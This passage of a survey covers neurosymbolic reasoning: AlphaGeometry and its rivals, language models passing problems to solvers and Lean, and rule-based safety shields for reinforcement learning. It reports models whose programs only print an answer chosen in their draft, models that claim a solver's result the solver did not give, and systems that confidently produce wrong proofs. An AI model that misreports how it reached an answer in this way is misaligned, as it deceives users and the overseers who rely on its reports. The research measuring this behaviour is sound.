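The new engine took 3.4 seconds on a set of problems that had taken the old one almost 20 minutes. Alone, it solved only two more of the 50 than the old one, because it still cannot add points. But it can test many more proposals in the same time.

AlphaGeometry can also handle two names for the same point. To prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a circle, the language model can define X′ as a point where one of the lines meets the circle. If the deduction engine then proves that X′ also lies on the other line, X and X′ must be the same point, so X lies on the circle.

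The new language model builds on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. The first model saw only the problem and its own earlier proposals. The new one also receives three lists from the symbolic side:

- facts that the engine has deduced;
- further facts that it could deduce if the goal were true;
- facts that hold in a numerical drawing but that the engine has not deduced.

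This couples the modules more tightly than before, though they still exchange only text. Several searches with different settings and models also run in parallel and share the facts they prove about the original problem.

The model's single best proposal is usually not enough. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 26 problems that its engine could not solve alone. It solved two of these when the model could make only its most likely proposal, and nine when the model could make 32 varied proposals. The rest needed a search through sequences of proposals. With the new engine, one model solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps, as many as the complete first AlphaGeometry system.

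Chervonyi and colleagues also found that training a model on formal or natural language made no difference to its score. But models trained in different ways proposed somewhat different points, and together they solved more problems. Much of the system's success seems to come from trying many varied points and checking them quickly.

### Rivals without a neural network

If that is right, cheaper sources of points should also do well, and so should strong methods that need no new points. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tested one of the latter. Wu's method turns a problem into polynomial equations. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes c(c − 2x) = 0, and the equality of the angles becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Since

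c · y(c − 2x) = y · c(c − 2x),

the conclusion follows from the premise whenever c is not zero, which means that B and C are different points.

On the same 30 problems, Wu's method solved 15, five more than Trinh and colleagues had reported for it. It took at most five seconds on 14 of these. On other problems the laptop ran out of memory, and four could not be entered in the software. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without the language model. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, because Wu's method solved two that AlphaGeometry had missed. The main drawback of Wu's method is that it doesn't produce proofs people can easily follow.

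Duan and colleagues' HAGeo uses a deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's but replaces the language model with a heuristic. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle or three lines that meet at one point. It then picks a few of these points at random, adds some arbitrary constructions, and runs the engine. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each.

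Adding points at random solved 25 problems, or 24 according to the introduction of the version that Duan and colleagues published in 2026. The older hand-written heuristics solved 18, so they were a weak baseline. They added points only where a diagram matched one of a few fixed patterns.

Duan and colleagues considered most of the 30 problems fairly easy, so they collected 409 that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. The table shows the share each method solved. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

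| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| All | 409 | 43% | 50% | 64% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry. To fit the time limit on one machine, the researchers kept only 16 partial solutions at each step of AlphaGeometry's search instead of 512. HAGeo's engine is also about 20 times faster and, like AlphaGeometry 2's, can handle two names for one point. The gap in results between HAGeo and random points is better evidence that the choice of points matters, but a simple heuristic was enough to produce it.

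These results don't settle whether the hardest problems require a trained model. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 of the original problems, as did TongGeometry, another neurally guided system, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). AlphaGeometry 2 also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used. Duan and colleagues did not run AlphaGeometry 2 on their 409 problems.

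### Why a bad proposal cannot spoil a proof

The language model is easy to replace because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on it. The model only adds points and supplies no facts about the existing ones. Every segment BC has a midpoint D, so anything the engine proves about A, B and C using D is also true without D. If the model had proposed a useless point, the engine would have wasted time deriving some irrelevant facts and then stopped. In Tirri's expert system, by contrast, the network supplied facts, and a wrong one could lead to a false conclusion.

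This argument assumes that the new point exists. If the model defined the new point as the intersection of two parallel lines, the engine would start from a contradiction and might prove something false. The system therefore has to reject constructions it cannot draw, and it checks proof steps numerically as well as logically.

A proof is also only as reliable as the engine's rules. The error that Duan and colleagues found was in a deduction, not in a proposed point, and they suspect a programming mistake. Newclid lists several original rules that lacked a necessary condition. One was, in effect, that the diagonals of a parallelogram have the same midpoint, but it didn't exclude four points on one line. With A, B, C and D at positions 0, 2, 5 and 7, the "sides" AC and BD count as parallel, and so do AD and BC, but the "diagonals" AB and CD have midpoints at 1 and 6. Newclid added the missing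 condition.

### What the geometry language leaves out

The engine can search so thoroughly because its language is narrow. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the first version could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the second can express 88% because it adds moving points, questions about the size of an angle, and sums of angles or distances. It still excludes solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations and problems about an arbitrary number of points. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) calls it a specialist's tool for this reason. Of the eight problems AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve, six could not be expressed in its language, and the other two needed advanced techniques that its engine lacks.

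Each problem also has to be translated into the system's geometry language. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that this language could express. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o and a different geometry language, and could automatically translate and check fewer than 20% of their problems.

A translation can also lose part of the problem. A 2004 problem requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but the formal version requires only a proof that P is on the line through them. AlphaGeometry's proof showed that one of the premises was unnecessary for this weaker conclusion. Trinh and colleagues present the result as a more general theorem but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that P lies between B and C.

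A more general language would not necessarily have helped. Lean, a language and proof checker for general mathematics, had gaps in its geometry library at the time of the 2024 IMO. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that many geometry problems were impractical even to state in Lean. DeepMind therefore used AlphaGeometry 2 for that year's geometry problem and AlphaProof, a system that works in Lean, for the others. AlphaGeometry 2 found a proof within 30 seconds, using one auxiliary point, and an IMO judge gave it full marks.

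## Language models that hand work to solvers and proof checkers

AlphaGeometry works only on problems that fit its geometry language. A general language model can use symbolic modules for a much wider range, because it can write in whatever formal language a module takes as input. In some systems, the model translates a question into logic or code and a solver works out the answer. In others, the model writes a complete formal proof and a checker accepts or rejects it. The simplest versions of both designs are loosely coupled, since the modules exchange only finished text. Both designs also depend on formalization, the translation of a statement from ordinary language into a formal one.

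### One misplaced "not"

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical solver-based system. A language model translates the problem and the question into formulas, a solver draws the conclusion, and a final step translates the result back into ordinary language. Depending on the type of problem, the solver may be a logic programming engine, a prover for first-order logic, a constraint solver, or Z3, which handles logic combined with arithmetic.

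Suppose a text says, "Not every motor has a spare. M3 is a motor," and the question is whether M3 has a spare. The solver tests a claim by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, the claim follows from the premises. The answer depends on how the language model translates the first sentence into logic.

| Formula for the first sentence | Meaning | Answer for M3 |
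|---|---|---|
| ∀x (Motor(x) → Spare(x)) | Every motor has a spare | True |
| ¬∀x (Motor(x) → Spare(x)) | Not every motor has a spare | Uncertain |
| ∀x (Motor(x) → ¬Spare(x)) | No motor has a spare | False |

The second formula is right. The motor without a spare could be M3 or another one, so neither "M3 has a spare" nor its opposite follows. But if the model puts the "not" after "for every x" instead of before it, the solver gets the third formula. It replaces x with M3 and, since M3 is a motor, derives that M3 has no spare. The solver reports no error because the formula is well formed and each step is valid, but the formula doesn't match the text.

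*Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined translations by GPT-4o and found quantifiers with the wrong scope, quantifiers that ranged over the wrong set of objects, and cases of "or" translated as "and".

### The gains of 2023

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five sets of logic problems. When a translation would not run, their system fell back on the model's own step-by-step reasoning.

| Problems | GPT-4 reasoning in steps | Logic-LM with GPT-4 | Translations that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
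|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deductions) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (artificial deductions) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives average improvements of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over step-by-step reasoning. These are relative gains across three models, equivalent to average gains of about 17 and 7 percentage points.

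The last two columns separate translations that break the rules of the formal language from translations that run but lead to a wrong answer. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but one answer in six was wrong, and GPT-4 did better without the solver. On AR-LSAT, two thirds of the translations failed to run. The solver answered only about 20% of all AR-LSAT questions correctly, so more than half of the system's correct answers there came from the fallback.

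When a translation failed to run, Pan and colleagues could send the solver's error message back to the model and ask for a correction. On FOLIO this raised the share of translations that ran from 80% to 86%, but accuracy among those that ran fell slightly. Error messages help the model fix syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but they don't reveal a misplaced "not". In later tests with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) also found that translation was accurate on the artificial datasets but a major source of failure on FOLIO and AR-LSAT.

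In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each problem into logical formulas ten times, ran each translation through a prover, and took the most common answer. With GPT-4, this method scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points higher than the model's own step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% and step-by-step reasoning scored 75.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the models wrote formulas and reasoned over them without the prover, they did no better than when they answered directly, so the improvement came from the prover rather than the translation.

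Voting removes occasional slips, but it cannot correct a misreading that the model makes every time. Some of LINC's failures came from obvious facts that were left unstated. In one example, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read "Walden". The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula encoded the fact that Harry was a person. In another case, the model turned a description of a Nazi German politician into a single predicate, so the prover could not infer that he was German.

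### When a solver still helps

Program-aided language models use the same division of labour for arithmetic. The model writes a Python program, and the interpreter does the calculation. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports that an early system of this kind scored 72% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4o scored 94.6% without any program. For each of four other tasks, the table compares GPT-4o alone with the best solver version that He and Wang tested.

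| Task | GPT-4o alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with the answer given and one input missing | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Word problems with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Hard logic-grid puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Deductions from everyday facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The solver helped most on problems that state every condition but require a long search. In a logic-grid puzzle, for example, the solver can try a value, find a conflict and go back, thousands of times. It did worst on problems about everyday facts, where the text omits much of what the deduction needs, though He and Wang tested only Prolog on these problems and gave the model no worked example.

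GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and newer models have overtaken some of these results. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested leading models from three dates on PrOntoQA. By June 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect without a solver. Models with fewer than 15 billion weights that only translated the problems for Z3 were also nearly perfect, and they needed about a fifth of the computation that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used. Z3 took one to ten milliseconds to solve each problem. The solver's advantage on such problems is now mostly that it needs little computation.

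The program also checked the small models' translations by using Z3 to test whether the claim and its opposite were each consistent with the premises. Every question had a definite answer, so exactly one of the two should have been consistent. If both were, the translation had lost information, and if neither was, it contained a contradiction. In either case the model had to translate the problem again. This check would not have caught the misplaced "not" above, which turns an uncertain answer into a definite one.

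Using a solver can reduce accuracy on planning problems. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) gave six models calendar, meeting and travel problems as well as logic grids. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program, with up to five chances to revise a program that failed to run or found no plan. For the four reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, direct answers were better in 12 of 16 model-task pairings. For the other two models, direct answers were better in four of eight.

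The researchers then looked for errors in programs written by GPT-5 and another model, Qwen3. Few programs defined or called the solver wrongly. Most errors in meaning (95% for Qwen3) were incorrectly written constraints, such as a period from 9 to 16 hours that should have run from 9 to 18. Revision repaired most programs that crashed, but nothing shows that a program needs revision when it prints a plausible but wrong plan.

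The programs got worse as problems grew because the model still had to transcribe every constraint, even though the solver did the searching. Small error rates add up across constraints, as they do over the steps of a long argument.

### Programs that only print the model's answer

Reasoning models write a long draft before their final output. Unlike the 2023 systems, they may solve the problem in the draft and then write a program around the solution. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied 2,000 drafts and programs by three models. In 85% of the drafts, the model had assigned or ruled out values itself, which was work meant for the solver. Usually this was only wasteful, because the program then computed the answer again.

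Of the programs that ran, 9% copied at least part of the answer from the draft, and 47 of these only printed an answer the model had already chosen. When the draft's answer was wrong, the programs that printed it or hard-coded some of its decisions were right in only one of 32 cases. Programs that searched independently were right in 32% of cases. A test that checks only the output can't distinguish these two kinds of program when the draft is right.

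Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and supplying the real values at run time, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy, because a model can hardly compute the answer in its draft without seeing the numbers.

A related problem appears when a language model claims to do the solver's work. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. The models translated the clauses into logic. Then either the solver Z3 judged the formulas, or the model judged them itself after being told to reach its answer by running the solver.

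| Model | No formulas | Model judges its own formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%, and three of the models did no better than that with Z3. The higher scores in the middle column are less trustworthy than they look, because all five models sometimes presented a result as coming from the formal reasoning when Z3 gave a different result for the same formulas. A model could get the right answer this way by adding an assumption that its formulas lacked, without saying so.

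Contracts rely heavily on such assumptions. One clause allowed the use of information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". To conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, one must assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, which the clause doesn't say. A lawyer may well make this assumption, but a solver will not. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption. In such cases, getting no answer from the solver can be more useful than a correct guess, since it shows the user that a premise is missing.

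In some recent systems, the model and the solver interact repeatedly. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a model to call a solver several times while it works on a problem. Logitext, the framework in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), alternates between running the solver and generating text with the model. These designs let the model use partial results, but the solver still works only from what the model has written for it.

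### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker has an easier task than a solver, because it doesn't have to find anything. Lean, the language DeepMind used for the non-geometry problems of the 2024 olympiad, lets people state theorems and write proofs by hand or with help from search programs and language models. Lean expands every proof into an expression in a small core language, and a program called the kernel then checks this expression step by step.

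Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of the statement as an object of that type. Let h be a proof that every motor has a spare, and m a proof that M3 is a motor. Then the expression

h M3 m

is a proof that M3 has a spare. The kernel works out that h applied to M3 gives "if M3 is a motor, it has a spare", that m supplies the condition, and that the result matches the theorem. If a language model wrote "h M4 m" instead, the kernel would reject it, since m says nothing about M4.

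As in AlphaGeometry, a bad proposal from the language model can waste time but can't make a correct checker accept an invalid proof, so only the checker's kernel has to be right. The kernel is small enough that people have written independent versions to check it against, and it has a short list of logical rules, while AlphaGeometry's engine has many geometric rules.

A user still has to check a Lean file for missing proofs and for added axioms that assume what the file ought to prove. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile. Lean warns when a file uses "sorry" and can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

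### AlphaProof

A checker can reject bad proofs, and its verdicts can also help train the model that writes the proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In Lean, the current state of a proof corresponds to a position on the board, and a proof step corresponds to a move. The attempt succeeds when nothing remains to be proved. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the steps that led to success.

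This requires a great many problems, and few existed in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to a summary of *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the model produced roughly 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem, and succeeded on 60% of single attempts.

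A rate of 60% would be poor for a system that answers people's questions, but it does little harm in training, where nobody needs the results. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and the system can practise by trying to prove or refute it.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Each problem is worth seven points, so the two systems earned 28 of 42, which Nature Asia (2025) describes as equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that the systems took several days of computation. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

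AlphaProof is hard to describe as loosely coupled, even though the model that proposes proofs and Lean, which checks them, can each run without the other. The model uses Lean throughout its search, and the results of Lean's checks shaped what it learned in training. The two parts exchange coarser information than those in DeepProbLog, because no gradient flows through Lean.

### Proofs in ordinary language

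A year later, formal proofs no longer seemed necessary for olympiad problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six 2025 problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access, under the contestants' time limits.

Part of the progress may have come from better underlying models, as with DeepMind's own move to ordinary language that year. But working in ordinary language also had practical advantages, since nobody had to translate the problems and the model could use any area of mathematics, including those that Lean's library covers poorly.

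The drawback is that people have to check the proofs. Three former olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, which is feasible for six problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that training could work this way at scale, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI evidently found another way to train its model but has not disclosed the details.

Research problems are harder to grade than olympiad problems because they have no model solution. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own work. They tested systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI did better with a newer model. Its chief scientist thought at least six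 of the proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs of such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments in full, and people at OpenAI helped to formalize them in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

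On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no formal proof.

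A day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. A sign error is easy to miss in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that depended on it. Experts have to search for such errors line by line in the results without a Lean proof, which would take hundreds of specialists at one referee per manuscript.

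Early reports disagreed about whether outside mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The Free Press Journal's account fits the second report better. It said that OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the work and that nobody had independently verified the claims. A few days is also too short for experts to review hundreds of research papers.

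A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important, or how the model found the proof. OpenAI says that nearly every paper in the release came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

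A Lean proof guarantees the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem that people had in mind. Take Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. It says that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two ways to write the claim about n:

1. There are numbers p and q such that p and q are prime **and** p + q = n.
2. There are numbers p and q such that **if** p and q are prime, **then** p + q = n.

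The two versions differ by one symbol in the formal text. The first is correct, but the second is trivial to prove because we can choose p = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition is false, which makes the whole statement true. Lean would accept this proof, and the file would appear to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) calls such statements "true-but-wrong". A common test of a formal statement is to look for a counterexample, but this exposes only false statements, so it misses the second version, which has no counterexample. Successful compilation is even weaker evidence that a statement means what was intended. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites several audits of existing collections that found statements with missing or added conditions in files that still compiled.

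Measured translation accuracy depends on the material. AlphaProof's translator was 60% accurate, while Gemini reached 75% with AlphaGeometry's narrower language. *FaithformBench* (2026) measures errors automatically by having a model translate steps from valid mathematical arguments into formal statements, then using a prover to try to refute them. If the prover succeeds, the translation must be wrong. The benchmark covers four specialized translators and four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Most of the specialized translators had fairly low failure rates on school word problems, but only one, Goedel, stayed below 10% on harder material. The test misses translations that change a step's meaning without making it false, so the true error rates are probably higher.

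For a single important theorem, people can check the statement themselves. This is much less work than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines may have a proof of hundreds of pages. They also have to read the definitions it uses. Many mathematicians have already relied on the definitions in Lean's shared library and had a chance to notice mistakes. But research papers often introduce new concepts, and if a model has written those definitions too, an error in one can change the meaning of every theorem that mentions it.

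## A rule-based shield around a learned controller

When Lean rejects a proof, the language model can try again, because nothing happens in the meantime. A program that controls a machine has to keep acting and may be unable to undo a bad action. A symbolic module called a shield can therefore stand between a neural network and the machine it controls. The network chooses the actions, and the shield blocks or replaces any that could break a safety rule. This counts as metaprocessing because the rules oversee the network.

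Most shields are for reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A shield can prevent accidents both during training and afterwards, and nobody has to verify the network.

### Working out which states are safe

Alarms and brakes often act too late if they respond only when a limit is near. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore compute in advance which states make a safety violation unavoidable. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. The network has to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

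People supply the shield with a specification and an abstraction. The specification states the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X) to ordinary logic. For example,

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. The abstraction is a simple model of the tank that lists which changes in the water level can follow each action. It contains no probabilities, but it has to include every change that could really happen.

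A program combines the two into a game with 602 states. The environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. To find the states from which it can avoid losing forever, the program works backwards:

1. It marks every state that breaks the specification as lost.
2. It also marks a state as lost if the environment can force the game from there into a lost state, whatever the controller does.
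3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost states.

The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region. In the tank example, the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 adds at most 6 litres before it can close again, which brings the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The valve also may not close when the level is below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before it can reopen.

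Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it has to. After any blocked action, a violation would be possible in some environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the controller did next.

A shield can give the network a list of permitted actions, or it can check the network's choice and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy trained without a shield. During training, however, the designer must decide what the network should learn when it proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The designer can penalize the proposal or give it the reward for the action that the shield chose. Giving it that reward does nothing to discourage unsafe proposals, and even a penalty may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

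Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings.

| Setting | Safety rules | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Simulated car circling a block | Don't hit a wall | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training |
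| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without any divers | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | As above | The best policy found much sooner |

Shields can also keep a network from learning the best behavior. On the grid with the opponent, the robot found the best route only when it could rank three actions and was not penalized for unsafe ones. Given a ranking, the shield carried out the robot's highest-ranked safe action instead of choosing a substitute itself.

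### What the guarantee covers

If the system starts in the winning region, it will never break the specification, however badly the network has learned, provided that three conditions hold:

1. **Correct specification:** the rules express what people mean by "safe".
2. **Adequate model:** the abstraction includes everything relevant that the real environment can do.
3. **Correct perception:** the shield receives accurate information about the current state.

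The tank can fail in all three ways. Its specification doesn't cover temperature, so the shield wouldn't stop the water from boiling. If a leak drains 2 litres a second and the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank will be empty two seconds later. If the gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open at a true level of 98 litres, which could overfill the tank. The proof is still valid in each case, just as a Lean proof can be valid when the statement it proves isn't the one intended.

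If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the controller counts as having won the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. The guarantee no longer applies after that.

Perception was easy for the shield in the 2017 experiments. In Seaquest, the network saw only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real vehicle would probably depend on another neural network to recognize pedestrians and lights, which could make mistakes or learn a reasoning shortcut.

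### Reweighting actions by their safety

If an obstacle appears in a camera image with probability 0.6, an ordinary shield has to round this to "yes" or "no". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that keeps the probability. It is written in ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends. Neural networks estimate the probabilities of facts, and rules turn these into the probability that each action is safe. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards one causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

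The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action, π(a), by the probability that the action is safe. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / Σ π(b) × P(safe | b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The table shows an example with three actions.

| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
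| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.69, which is the original policy's chance of acting safely. The shielded policy's chance is 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting never lowers the chance of acting safely, as measured by the program. This guarantee is much weaker than an ordinary shield's. The system still picks the dangerous action B 9% of the time. Blocking B completely would raise the chance of acting safely to 0.90. If all three actions were equally dangerous, reweighting would change nothing. The formula blocks unsafe actions completely, as an ordinary shield does, only when every safety probability is 0 or 1.

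Unlike the earlier shields, the formula lets gradients pass through it, so the coupling is tight. With a blocking shield, training often updates the network's policy as if that policy alone had picked the actions, which can keep it from finding the best safe policy. Yang and colleagues train the shielded policy directly, passing gradients back through the ProbLog program. They also add a semantic loss that penalizes a low chance of acting safely. Because the program evaluates every action, the network can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

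Yang and colleagues compared their method with an unshielded network and with a blocking shield in three simple games, each in two versions. In Stars, the player collects stars and avoids fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the car has to stay off the grass. The table shows the number of violations during training when the shields used slightly noisy sensors. The numbers are scaled separately for each version.

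| Game | No shield | Blocking shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The probabilistic shield did not reduce reward overall. On a similar scale, average reward was 0.68 with it, 0.62 with the blocking shield and 0.64 without a shield. Removing the semantic loss raised average violations to 0.49. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose the weight of the semantic loss separately for each game to minimize violations. The test of noisy perception was mild, as the sensors were more than 99% accurate.

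Even with perfect sensors, the blocking shield led to more violations than no shield in both versions of Car Racing. Its model was inadequate because the rules considered only where the grass was and ignored the car's speed, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car off the track.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but soon requires much more computation. In Pacman, extending the rules from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57, while the compiled circuit grew from 116 nodes to 8,246. The four-step circuit had 373,676 nodes and took 27 seconds to evaluate, so the researchers report no game results for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which extends these shields to options (actions that last several steps), adds that future events can be cumbersome to specify exactly.

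### Measuring the uncertainty

Newer shields try to make weaker assumptions about perception and the model. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume the system's dynamics are known but its perception makes mistakes. They use labelled examples to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake. If a detector recognizes 95 of 100 obstacles, for instance, its true rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The shield tracks all beliefs about the current state that are consistent with these intervals and the observations so far. It allows only actions that meet a minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. In four case studies, the shield was safer than existing methods.

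The guarantee now depends on the true error rates lying within the intervals, which is likely if the labelled examples resemble the system's operating conditions. A detector tested in daylight may have a very different error rate at night.

Shields that limit the probability of harm usually need the exact probability of each outcome, which engineers rarely know. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only a range for each probability and assumes the worst case within those ranges. Under mild assumptions, it permits all the policies that are safe across the ranges, and no others.

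### From water tanks to advanced AI

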